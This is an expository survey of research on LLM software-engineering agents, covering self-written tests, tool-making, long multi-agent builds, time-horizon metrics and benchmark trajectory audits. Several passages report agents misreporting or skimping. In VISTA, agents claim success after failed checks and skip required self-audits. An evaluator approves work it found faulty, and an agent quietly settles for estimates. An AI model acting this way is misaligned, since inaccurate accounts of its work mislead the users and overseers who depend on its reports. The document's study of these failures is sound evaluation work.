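A test that measures finished work poorly can still help an agent while it works. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. They ran six models from late 2025 in a simple agent harness that let each model decide whether to write tests.

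The models differed widely in how often they wrote tests. GPT-5.2 created a test file in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 created one in 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Such comparisons cannot show whether tests help, because the models differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the prompt, asking two models to write new test files and two others not to.

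| Model | Instruction | Runs that changed as asked | Problems solved | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 37% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 68% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 75% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −33% |

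None of the changes in the number of problems solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, which gives an idea of how much results can vary between two runs.

Writing tests may still help. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer problems, and the intervals include a loss of about six percentage points. On the 373 problems where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. This hints that stopping did some harm, although DeepSeek's own behavior determined which problems were in that group. Each problem also had only one run under each prompt, and some of the original runs used a slightly different version of the harness.

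More importantly, the experiment restricted only new test files. An agent could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it, so GPT-5.2's figure of 2.4% doesn't mean that it rarely checked its work.

The models used their test files to inspect values as well as to pass or fail code. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements per problem that printed a value and only five that checked one. The other models that wrote many tests showed the same pattern. Printing a value gives the model information to interpret, as when the agent in the Safari run measured the width of a text box. The formula for accepting and rejecting work does not cover this use, which may be the more valuable one.

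These results could mean that agents succeed because they test their work, or that test writing is a habit from training with little effect on the outcome. Test writing differed greatly between models given the same problems and prompt. This gives the second view some support, because it suggests that the habit comes from the model and not from the needs of the task. But Chen and colleagues did not examine how the models acquired it.

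Shinn and colleagues' experiments support the first view. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 60% with tests alone, and 68% with both tests and written explanations. With explanations alone it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and kept changing it. Each difference of eight points is only four problems, so this is weak evidence that tests can help an agent decide when to stop.

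Lu and colleagues provide better evidence by training a model to write tests. They first trained a small Qwen3 model on records of agents repairing software, then added records of agents writing tests. On SWE-bench Verified, its average success rate rose from 67.5% to 71.8%, and its runs became about a quarter shorter. It also improved on two other sets of problems. However, the added records contained 4 billion tokens, compared with 1.9 billion for the original training, and the study had no control with the same amount of extra repair data. The improvement may have come from general skills, such as finding its way around a project, rather than from better tests.

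New test files seem to make little difference when an agent is repairing a project that already has tests. Running the program probably matters more, since in the experiment with desktop programs, even debugging from code and logs alone prevented most startup failures. Chen and colleagues' results do not cover agents that build a project from scratch, which have no existing tests to rely on.

### Tools that agents make during a run

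Besides tests, agents can write tools for searching, editing and inspecting a project. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added this option to the same simple harness that Chen and colleagues later used. The agent starts with only a command line, and its prompt includes instructions for saving a script as a tool. After every step, it receives a message with an instruction to consider whether a new tool would help.

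Some of the tools made errors easier to notice. The standard command `sed` gives no warning when the text it should replace is missing, so an agent may believe it has edited a file that has not changed. One agent wrote an editing tool that warned when the text was missing. Another wrote a tool to display library catalogue records in a human-readable format.

On SWE-bench Verified, all four models solved more problems with this option:

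| Model | Command line only | With tool-making |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The gains are 16 to 24 problems out of 500, and chance is unlikely to explain gains that large in all four models. Sonnet's average cost rose from $0.56 to $0.68 per problem. However, Xia and colleagues took the plain harness's results from earlier runs instead of running it again.

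A smaller experiment casts doubt on whether the tools themselves caused the improvement. On 50 problems, Sonnet solved 62% without tool-making, 64% when the prompt invited it to make tools, and 76% when it also received the reminder after every step. It made nearly as many tools with the invitation alone (2.9 per problem) as with the added reminder (3.3). The reminder may have led to better tools, or it may have helped by making the model stop and think. A control group that received a similar reminder but could not save scripts would distinguish these explanations.

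Tool-making can also hurt performance. The score of GPT-5-nano, the weakest model tested, fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 problems. The model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Later work shows that what agents make depends on the setting. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked on computer tasks with a folder for saving scripts. It saved at least one script in 85% of the tasks and 776 in total, but ran only a quarter of them more than once. Single-use scripts can still be worthwhile. In one task, the agent combined all the images on a desktop into one so that it could search them all at once for medical records.

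*El Agente Forjador* (2026) describes agents that prepare their tools before starting on problems in quantum simulation. Its developers expected the agents to repair these tools often while solving the problems, but Claude Opus 4.6 edited a tool in only 6.0% of the rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.2%. Neither made a new tool during this stage. The developers suggest that stronger models write tools that work the first time.

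Researchers have had trouble isolating the value of such tools. *OpenSage* (2026) describes an agent for security work that builds new tools out of supplied ones, and explains that turning off tool-making would also make the supplied tools unusable in practice. *VESTA* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison on a statistical task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with both its own tools and experts' tools than with the experts' tools alone, which suggests that its tools filled gaps in the experts' set.

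These studies mostly measure whether the agent completes its task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that this doesn't measure the quality of the tools, and proposes testing whether a growing collection of tools still works when an agent reuses, combines and changes them. A faulty measuring tool matters more if an agent keeps it, because every later check that relies on it can repeat the same error.

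## Long unattended builds and what they show about planning

Building a whole application takes more planning than fixing one bug or copying one page. The agent has to decide what to build first and what to postpone, and it may discover hours later that an early decision was wrong. During 2026, several developers and research groups left agents to attempt such builds, and some removed parts of the system to find out which mattered.

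### What would count as planning

Suppose that a user makes a request and the agent works in rounds. In each round it follows a plan, produces a version of the program and tests it. The agent sets subgoals in advance if it writes each round's plan before it starts on that round's version. It revises them on evidence if different test results would have led to a different plan for the next round. It keeps to the goal if, after hours of work, the last version still answers the original request rather than an easier one that the agent drifted into. An agent that does all three is planning in a fairly strong sense. A to-do list alone is much weaker evidence of planning, since the agent may write one from habit and then ignore it.

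The rival account assumes less about the agent's ability to plan. Training data includes many software projects, so a model may have learned a routine of listing features, building them in order and running some tests. The agent harness can supply the rest by prompting the model to plan or test at set times and by storing information the model will need later. The result might look just like the work of an agent that plans.

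The effects of training and the harness are also hard to separate. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) kept one model fixed across 35 releases of agent harnesses, because an update can change which tools the model has or when its loop ends. But it notes that developers reportedly train some models, including Claude, for use with particular harnesses. Training could therefore give a model habits that people first wrote into a harness.

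Removing one component at a time helps distinguish these explanations. If the work gets worse without a planning step, the model was not doing that planning unprompted. If the work is just as good, the model can manage without the step, though it may still be following a routine.

Unfamiliar tasks are a better test of routines. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 improved the standing instructions and a few other parts of a harness for another model, LongCat-2.0, over four rounds, using three system optimization tasks. The new harness also helped on other tasks of that kind, and with a different model, but not on unrelated tasks. It apparently supplied know-how about one kind of work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, automatic changes to the harness often helped less than using more computation,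 but they brought clear gains on two long, unfamiliar games. So the harness may matter most on the kind of long task that people cite as evidence of planning.

### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran described a harness that divides a build among three agents, all running Claude. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It is told to be ambitious about features but leave technical details open, since a mistake in the plan would spread to everything built on it. The generator builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator opens the running application through Playwright, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

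Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. This gives them a written definition of "done" before any code exists to influence it. For one sprint, the definition included 27 criteria for a level editor.

That editor was part of a program for making simple 2D games. Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request to Claude Opus 4.5 working alone and to the full system. The lone agent's program looked right until Rajasekaran tried to play a game made with it. The characters appeared but did not respond to the controls, because the code connecting them to the game was broken. The full system planned 16 features in ten sprints, and its games were playable but still had faults, including a character that sank into the platform it landed on and a wall too high to jump.

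The full system cost over 20 times as much as the lone agent. For the same money, Rajasekaran could have run the lone agent 20 times and kept the best program, or told it that the controls did not work. Each ran only once, and the system's designer judged both programs. The comparison shows that the full system can produce a better program, but gives little evidence of how much of the improvement came from planning.

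### What the removals showed

Rajasekaran first tried cutting the harness back drastically. The results got worse, and it became hard to tell which parts had mattered. The next attempt removed one component at a time:

| Component removed | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Division into sprints | Opus 4.6 | The generator worked coherently for over two hours without it |
| Planner | Opus 4.6 | The agent started building at once and attempted too little |
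| Evaluation after every sprint, with checks only at the end | Opus 4.6 | The evaluator became unnecessary for easier work but still found faults in harder work |

Rajasekaran had dropped another component before building this harness. An older harness, made for Sonnet 4.5, regularly replaced the agent with a fresh copy that worked from written handover notes. It did this because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, and summarizing the conversation did not fix this. Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, so it did not need the fresh starts.

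Removing the sprints from the harness gives some support to the view that the newer model, Opus 4.6, plans. Something has to divide a two-hour build into manageable pieces, and once the harness stopped doing this, the model must have done it. However, the model, the sprints and the timing of the evaluation all changed at about the same time. The account also gives no scores, and its two main examples are different applications.

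The results without the planner, however, suggest that the model could set subgoals in advance but often didn't. The planner was also Claude, so the model could write an ambitious specification when asked, but it did not when given only the user's request. Part of the difference may come from the planner's instruction to be ambitious, which the generator working alone did not have.

The simplified system then built a music production program for the browser in about four hours, for $124. The evaluator called the first version a strong app but found that users could not drag clips of music along the timeline. In the next round it found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. A screenshot would not have shown either fault. The finished program had the basic parts of a music studio, and Rajasekaran composed a short piece with it entirely through prompts. The evaluator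 was less useful for judging the music, because Claude cannot hear.

### How agents judge their own work

When Rajasekaran asked agents to evaluate their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when it was plainly mediocre to a person. The problem was worst for design, where no test can show whether the work is good.

Adding a separate evaluator only partly solved the problem. In early runs it would find real faults, then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. It also tested superficially. This leniency raises the rate of false acceptance, *b* in the earlier formula, and so the share of accepted work that is wrong. Rajasekaran searched the evaluator's logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt to correct them. This took several rounds but was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

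A tuned evaluator depends on the judgment of the person who tuned it, even though it is independent of the generator. Tuning improves the agent's estimate of the user's opinion, *u*(*v*), by putting much of that opinion into the prompt. Someone with different taste would have to tune the evaluator again.

Rajasekaran also used the method for web design, with criteria for coherence, originality, craft and usability. Rajasekaran gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others. Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds, which took up to four hours in total. The evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one. Later versions tended to be more complicated.

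Some of the improvement came from including the criteria in the generator's prompt, not from feedback. Even the first versions were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. The phrase "museum quality", used to describe the best designs, made the designs look more alike.

The most striking run was for the website of a fictional Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the agent had made a polished but conventional dark page. In the tenth, it abandoned this design and built a 3D room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways that led to other galleries. Rajasekaran had not seen a single attempt produce anything like it. The model came up with the idea of the room, but the harness had told it to decide after every evaluation whether to refine the design or switch to a completely different one. The run therefore doesn't show that the agent would have rethought its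 plan without being prompted to consider it.

### Plans revised over many rounds

Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system in *Harness-of-Harness* (HoH), but they tested it quantitatively and with controls. HoH runs an ordinary agent harness three times in each round, always with the same model. A planner reads the request *S*, the current program and the last test results, then writes a plan *D*ₜ. Each plan must repair known problems and also add a small new capability, so that the agent doesn't spend every round only on repairs. A developer carries out the plan. A tester then examines a read-only copy of the program and passes its findings *E*ₜ to the next planner.

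Yan and colleagues compared HoH with a single run of the same harness and model, testing three harness-model pairs on three benchmarks. In GameCraft-Bench the agent builds playable games, in FrontierSWE it works on difficult engineering and research tasks, and in ProgramBench it rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. After three rounds, HoH scored higher in all nine comparisons, with an average relative gain of 52%. The gains ranged from 10% for GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench to 83% for MiniMax-M3 on FrontierSWE.

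To allow for the extra work in three rounds, Yan and colleagues also prompted the ordinary agent to continue for a second and third pass. These are the average scores of GPT-5.5 on 45 games, out of 100, with the tokens used per game in millions:

| Passes | Ordinary agent | Tokens | HoH | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 2.6 | 59.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 4.6 | 64.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 6.3 | 71.5 | 8.4 |

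Telling the ordinary agent to continue would have produced about 40% of HoH's total gain (8.7 of 21.9 points). A larger budget alone probably doesn't explain the rest, since two rounds of HoH scored 6.6 points more than three ordinary passes and used fewer tokens.

The first row is the most relevant to planning. In the first round, the tester's findings come too late to affect the program, so HoH's ten-point lead must come from the earlier steps. The agent had a written plan and was instructed to test after every change. GPT-5.5 evidently did better work when it had to plan first and test as it went. The first-round gain was 6.9 points for MiniMax-M3 but only 1.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which made nearly all of its progress in later rounds.

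Yan and colleagues then removed parts of HoH, again with GPT-5.5 and three rounds. The score fell from 71.5 to 63.4 when the agent kept its first plan for all three rounds, and to 65.2 when the planner wrote a new plan each round without receiving the test results. Most of the benefit of replanning therefore depended on those results, as one would expect if the model was revising its subgoals in response to what went wrong. When the agent had to rebuild the game from scratch every round, it scored 63.7 and used a third more tokens.

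The frozen plan was a harsh test, though. Each plan covers only a small step, so an agent that receives the first one three times gets no instructions for the rest of the game. The harness also triggered replanning after each test, so the experiment shows that GPT-5.5 could make good use of evidence when told to reconsider, but not how often it would have reconsidered on its own.

HoH also kept improving over longer runs. On FrontierSWE, Yan and colleagues let GPT-5.5 continue for ten rounds and compared every version with the others and with the single run. The third version won 39% of its comparisons, the ninth won 76%, and the tenth won 73%. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but these win rates don't measure how much better they were.

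### A shooting game built in 70 rounds

For their longest run, Yan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to build *Fusepoint*, a first-person shooter. The player has five minutes to capture two points in order and defuse a bomb in three stages, against 18 enemies. The game has separate endings for success and failure. People wrote these requirements, along with acceptance criteria and some guidance on testing and visual style. After that, the agents chose what to build in each round, and people only restored the network or the connection to the model when either failed.

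After 70 rounds over several days, the agents had a playable game. The tester had recorded 81 faults, and 65 were closed by the end, which suggests that the agents kept returning to unfinished work. They mostly added features in the early rounds and made repairs in the later ones.

Progress was also unstable. Seventeen faults were reopened because a later change broke something that the tester had already verified. Since each of those must have been closed before, the tester closed faults at least 82 times, and about one closure in five did not last. The tester's verdict was often out of date a few rounds later, even if it was right when given. HoH could handle this because it kept a written history outside the model's memory. A person would also use an issue list for a project of this size, so relying on one does not rule out planning, but the harness did help keep the model working towards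 the goal.

Yan and colleagues describe the game as complete, although 16 faults remained open. They report no player ratings and did not compare the system with an ordinary agent run for the same number of days. *Fusepoint* therefore shows that such a run can stay productive, but it provides much less evidence about which part of the system kept it productive.

### A compiler built without an overall plan

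A long build can succeed with very little planning by the agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions for a processor. They worked for two weeks in February 2026 or shortly before, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost almost $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

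Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a simple harness that ran each agent in a loop, starting a new session whenever the last one ended. The loop was designed to run indefinitely, but one agent stopped its own by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it. No agent directed the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name, and usually chose what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

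This worked because the agents had excellent tests. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected test suites for compilers, watched for mistakes and wrote new checks to catch them. With hundreds of independent failing tests, 16 agents could each pick one and fix it. An agent that works this way can get a long way without planning more than one step ahead.

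The rule failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it is effectively one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a test oracle. His new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the selected files. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of them with GCC and try again. Halving the number of possible files each time would find one bad file among 1,024 in ten tests. This let each agent look for a different bug.

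A person divided the problem this way, and it was the best piece of planning in the project. The agents did the programming, which was hard. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big project. So good tests were not enough without a capable model. Compilers are also a standard subject with plenty of published code, which must have helped, even though the agents had no internet access during the build.

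The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the code it produced ran slower than code from GCC with all optimizations switched off. Starting Linux on some processors requires a component that fits into 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, as in *Fusepoint*, until Carlini added stricter automatic tests. He warns against treating a run of passing tests as proof that the work is finished, because it seldom is.

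Chris Lattner, the creator of the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary (2026), Lattner mainly concluded that AI now automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. The project's division of labour fits this conclusion.

### A nine-and-a-half-hour run that nobody watched

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, left more of the planning to the agent. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he describes asking Claude Fable 5 for software to help researchers sort large numbers of messy answers, such as explanations of why people like a book. The program had to check how well an AI's judgements agreed with people's. The model first wrote a 19-page design document, then worked from it for nine and a half hours.

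A long document followed by a long build looks like setting subgoals and holding to them, but Mollick could not see most of the agent's decisions, so readers cannot tell from his account whether it followed the document, revised it or largely ignored it. He found the software extremely sophisticated, though he had spent only about an hour with it. As an expert in such research, he also spotted errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had asked for, and had the agent correct them.

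In another of his projects, an agent stopped too soon. Mollick asked for a map of travel times from various cities, based on real data. The agent sent out other agents for research and collected data on over 2,200 flights, along with train timetables and road speeds, but it only estimated the times for remote places such as Greenland. Mollick noticed this only because he looked at Greenland. When he told the agent to get the actual times, it found out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island in the Pacific. It could have done this research from the start, but it had treated the map as finished by a lower standard than Mollick's.

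### What time horizons measure

Nine and a half hours of running time says little about how hard a task was, since an agent can be slow or go round in circles. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a better measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If *h* is the time that a task takes a person and *H* is the horizon, the model's chance of success is roughly

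*P*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*H*)^*β*),

where *β* determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. At *h* = *H* the chance is one half.

In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November, adding tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

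For 80% success, the formula gives *h* = *H* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* were 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on five-hour tasks, so the horizon is not the length of work it can do reliably.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

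Long horizons are indirect evidence about planning. A model and harness that complete a task of many hours must keep the work organized somehow, but the score does not show how. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability *s*, and that it never recovers from a mistake. It then completes the task with probability *s*ⁿ, which falls to one half at *n* = ln 2 / (−ln *s*). With *s* = 0.99 that is 69 steps, and with *s* = 0.995 it is 138. Halving the rate of mistakes therefore roughly doubles the length of task that the agent can complete half the time, even if it plans no differently. An agent that learned to notice its mistakes and change course would also get a longer horizon, and that would be much closer to planning.

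Models do worse on tasks without a checkable answer, which depend more on choosing worthwhile subgoals. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The comparison is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's own measurements, but real projects are clearly messier than test tasks.

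### Code that is hard to understand

A build can reach its goal and still have poor code. In *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher says he has had little success using loops for code he cares about. He finds that current models write code that is "too defensive, too complex, too local in its reasoning". When something goes wrong, they add a safeguard at that spot instead of changing the design so that the error cannot happen.

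Suppose a calendar program stores each event's start and end, and some events end before they begin. An agent may add a check to the screen where the fault appeared, then to the next, and so on. Storing the start and a length that can't be negative would make the error impossible everywhere. Each added check lets the program pass more tests, so a loop that runs until the tests pass will keep adding checks. Ronacher argues that the program then seems more robust while becoming harder to understand. He thinks that agents left alone for half an hour in mid-2026 wrote worse code than he had written with them the previous autumn.

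If Ronacher is right, this is a planning failure that tests of finished software will mostly miss. An agent could complete every feature on its list while losing the overall design. However, he relies on his own experience and taste and measures none of this.

One answer is to have separate agents review the design. Rajasekaran's evaluator graded code quality, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicated code and another to criticize the compiler's structure. Carlini judged the resulting code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's, so such reviewers may reduce the problem without solving it. They are also models, so they could share the habits Ronacher dislikes.

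Another answer is that people may not need to understand all the code they use. Ronacher wants to be able to explain his software without asking an AI, but wonders whether he will still feel that way in a few years. He already uses loops happily for experiments, performance measurements and other throwaway code. They also work well for translating a program into another language, because the agent can test the translation against the original program and follow its design instead of inventing one. He has used them to translate his own MiniJinja software into Go.

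Mollick's research software is harder to defend on these grounds, because he published it for other people to use and modify. He expects a software engineer to find and fix the bugs he missed, which will be much easier if the agent's code is readable.

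## Process records from benchmarks

A benchmark score measures the finished program, and agents can reach the same score in different ways. For example, one agent may study the design, test every page and report the faults it couldn't fix, while another never opens the design, skips the tests and says that everything works. Researchers can tell the two apart by reading the trajectory, the full record of an agent's actions and their results during one run.

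Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that final scores can be too high or too low. An agent may score well by copying a repair from the project's stored history, or badly because the test is faulty. On a customer-service benchmark about airline bookings, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered leading agents' measured reliability (solving a task five times out of five) by nearly 50%. They consider process records necessary for a trustworthy evaluation, but not sufficient.

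### Building apps with no user to ask

The revised version of *VISTA*, from September 2026, reports scores and trajectories. Its tasks are to build 18 web and mobile applications from designs made in Figma, a design program. The researchers avoided live websites because the sites' code may have been in the models' training data. People marked 8,487 components in the designs, such as buttons, links and text fields. The researchers had first tried using agents for this, but the agents' marks often differed from people's on small controls.

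Fourteen agent systems, each pairing a model with a harness, then built the applications. In the fullest version of a task, the agent receives a written description, a screenshot of each page and a structure file listing the elements on the page and their positions. The mobile tasks also require a server and a database to supply the app's content. The mobile instructions state that "There is NO user available" and that the agent should settle open choices silently. The web instructions list eight checks for the agent to pass before it declares the work done, including starting the application from scratch, logging in and visiting every page.

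A program then looks for each marked control in the finished application and tries it out. Control *i* gets a placement score *L*ᵢ and a behaviour score *B*ᵢ, both between 0 and 1, and the joint score for all *N* controls is

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ *L*ᵢ*B*ᵢ.

Suppose a page has one button that is exactly where it should be but does nothing (*L* = 1, *B* = 0) and another that works but is far out of place (*L* = 0.15, *B* = 1). The page averages 0.575 for placement and 0.5 for behaviour, but its joint score is only 0.075 because neither button both works and is in the right place.

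In the benchmark's first version, from May 2026, the program awards these marks after lining the page up with the design, so a page that is uniformly too low loses no marks. For placement, it divides the area where the control and its target overlap by the total area they cover, and gives full marks if this ratio is at least 0.3. A button that is half its own width out of place has a ratio of one third, so it still gets full marks, while one that is 500 pixels away gets 0.15. The behaviour checks are basic. A text field has to accept text, a menu has to open, and a link has to lead to another page, so a link to the wrong page might pass.

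The best systems scored 0.553 on web applications and 0.378 on mobile ones. On the web tasks, 13 of the 14 systems scored higher for placing controls than for making them work. The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring, since a stricter overlap rule would lower the placement scores, but its direction agrees with earlier findings that a page can look right without working properly. In the May version, which tested four systems, GPT-5.5 made the pages that looked most like the designs and had the best placement score (0.60), but it had the worst behaviour score (0.28) and the worst joint score.

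*VISTA* also compares its measures with human ratings. CLIP similarity, the embedding score that barely changed for broken copies in earlier tests, had almost no correlation with these ratings. The May version used CLIP to measure visual quality, with the caveat that CLIP cannot verify exact spacing or type. Ranking agents by CLIP similarity alone would therefore be a very poor guide to which results people prefer.

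### What the agents skipped

In 44.5% of the trajectories, the agent never opened a design screenshot. The share was 71.1% for Codex and 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor. The agents had clear instructions to look at the design screenshots. The mobile prompt requires them to open each one before building that screen, and includes a note that listing the file or reading its bytes "is not the same thing".

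Some of these runs may have had no screenshot to open, because in one condition the agent receives only the written description. *VISTA* gives the 44.5% as a share of all audited trajectories without stating whether they include text-only runs. Text-only runs are probably a small part, because the comparison of conditions covered only two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models ran in different harnesses, so text-only runs would also do little to explain why Codex differed so much from the others.

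An agent with the structure file could often manage without the picture, since the file gives the wording and coordinates of the elements. Working without the picture would barely change the joint score, which doesn't measure colours or lettering, though a person looking at the page might notice the difference at once.

The agents skipped the required self-audit even more often, in 73.0% of trajectories. In this audit, the agent must reread the description of each page of a web application, go through the structure file, reopen the screenshot and search the code for every named element. The audit is tedious, but it is the step most likely to reveal a missing part of the page.

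In 8.3% of trajectories, the agent reported success after a check had failed. This figure probably understates how often reports of success were unsupported, because an agent that never runs the audit has no failed check on record.

Agents do run some kinds of check. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which set programming tasks that called for new tests, Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. Agents often skip auditing a page against a picture, perhaps because it takes many steps and a judgement at each one, while a test suite runs with one command and returns a clear result. The tasks and models also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

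Giving agents more information made them do more without clearly improving their work. In *VISTA*, agents scored 0.007 higher with screenshots and text than with text alone (95% interval −0.092 to 0.107). Adding the structure file changed the score by −0.023 (−0.105 to 0.061). These intervals are wide relative to Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.412 on the web tasks, so screenshots could have helped substantially or done harm.

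The revision also weakens a finding from the May version, which reported that letting agents choose their own programming framework raised the average joint score from 0.229 to 0.264 and treated this as the most important change in conditions. When the researchers later compared the same agents on the same tasks, the effect was 0.0006, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.075.

### From reading to building to checking

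Trajectories also show when an agent does each kind of work. The May version of *VISTA* divides each run into ten equal parts and sorts the actions into reading, writing, checking, failures and everything else. All four systems mostly read at the start, wrote in the middle and did more checking towards the end.

This is the order a careful programmer would follow, but a learned routine would produce the same chart. What the agent does after something unexpected is more informative. To study this, the researchers counted how often each kind of action followed each other kind:

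*P*(*j* | *i*) = *n*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *n*ᵢₖ

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times an action of type *j* came straight after one of type *i*. After a failure, the Claude models were much more likely to go back to reading, as a programmer diagnosing a fault would. The GPT models moved on to a wider mix of actions. After a check, too, the Claude models more often returned to reading or checked again, while the GPT models more often turned to bookkeeping. Every Claude model ran in Claude Code and every GPT model in Codex, so the habit could belong to either the model or the harness.

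In all four systems, an agent that had just written code usually went on to write more. The agents built in long stretches and checked late. They did not normally display the page after every change, even when the task gave them a picture to match.

They also preferred to write whole files. Claude Opus, which had the best joint score of the four, produced about 99% of its changed text this way, and GPT-5.5, which had the worst, about 88%. An agent building an application from nothing has to create most of its files anyway. Across all runs, making small, targeted edits correlated only weakly with the joint score (−0.145), so the difference between the two models doesn't mean that rewriting works better.

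### Rebuilding a game from its pixels

*GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a running game, so they had to find out what the game was by playing it. Agents in *VISTA* could also read a description of what they had to build. The 25 games in *GameReplica* are puzzles and board games such as Sokoban, Connect Four and the Tower of Hanoi. Each has five levels of difficulty, for a total of 125 tasks. The harder levels add new rules, such as a lock that needs a key, and then step limits and ways to lose.

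The agent can click, press keys, reset the game and take screenshots. The game runs in a separate container, so the agent can't read the game's code, and the agent has no general internet access. It has two hours to deliver a web page that recreates the game and a list of the rules it has worked out. Two other models judge how many of the true rules appear in the list, how many the web page's code implements, and how closely the copy resembles the original. The overall score is the average of the three.

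All six models ran in Claude Code, with three runs per task:

| Model | Rules in the list | Rules in the code | Appearance | Overall | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2 | 67.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 43.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 27.9 | 12.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 13.6 | 31.3 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 12.8 | 21.0 |
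| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 16.4 |

Every model copied the look of the games better than their rules. A screenshot shows what a board looks like, but an agent has to try an illegal move to learn that the game forbids it. Every model's code also contained more of the rules than its written list did, so the lists left out rules that the agents had implemented.

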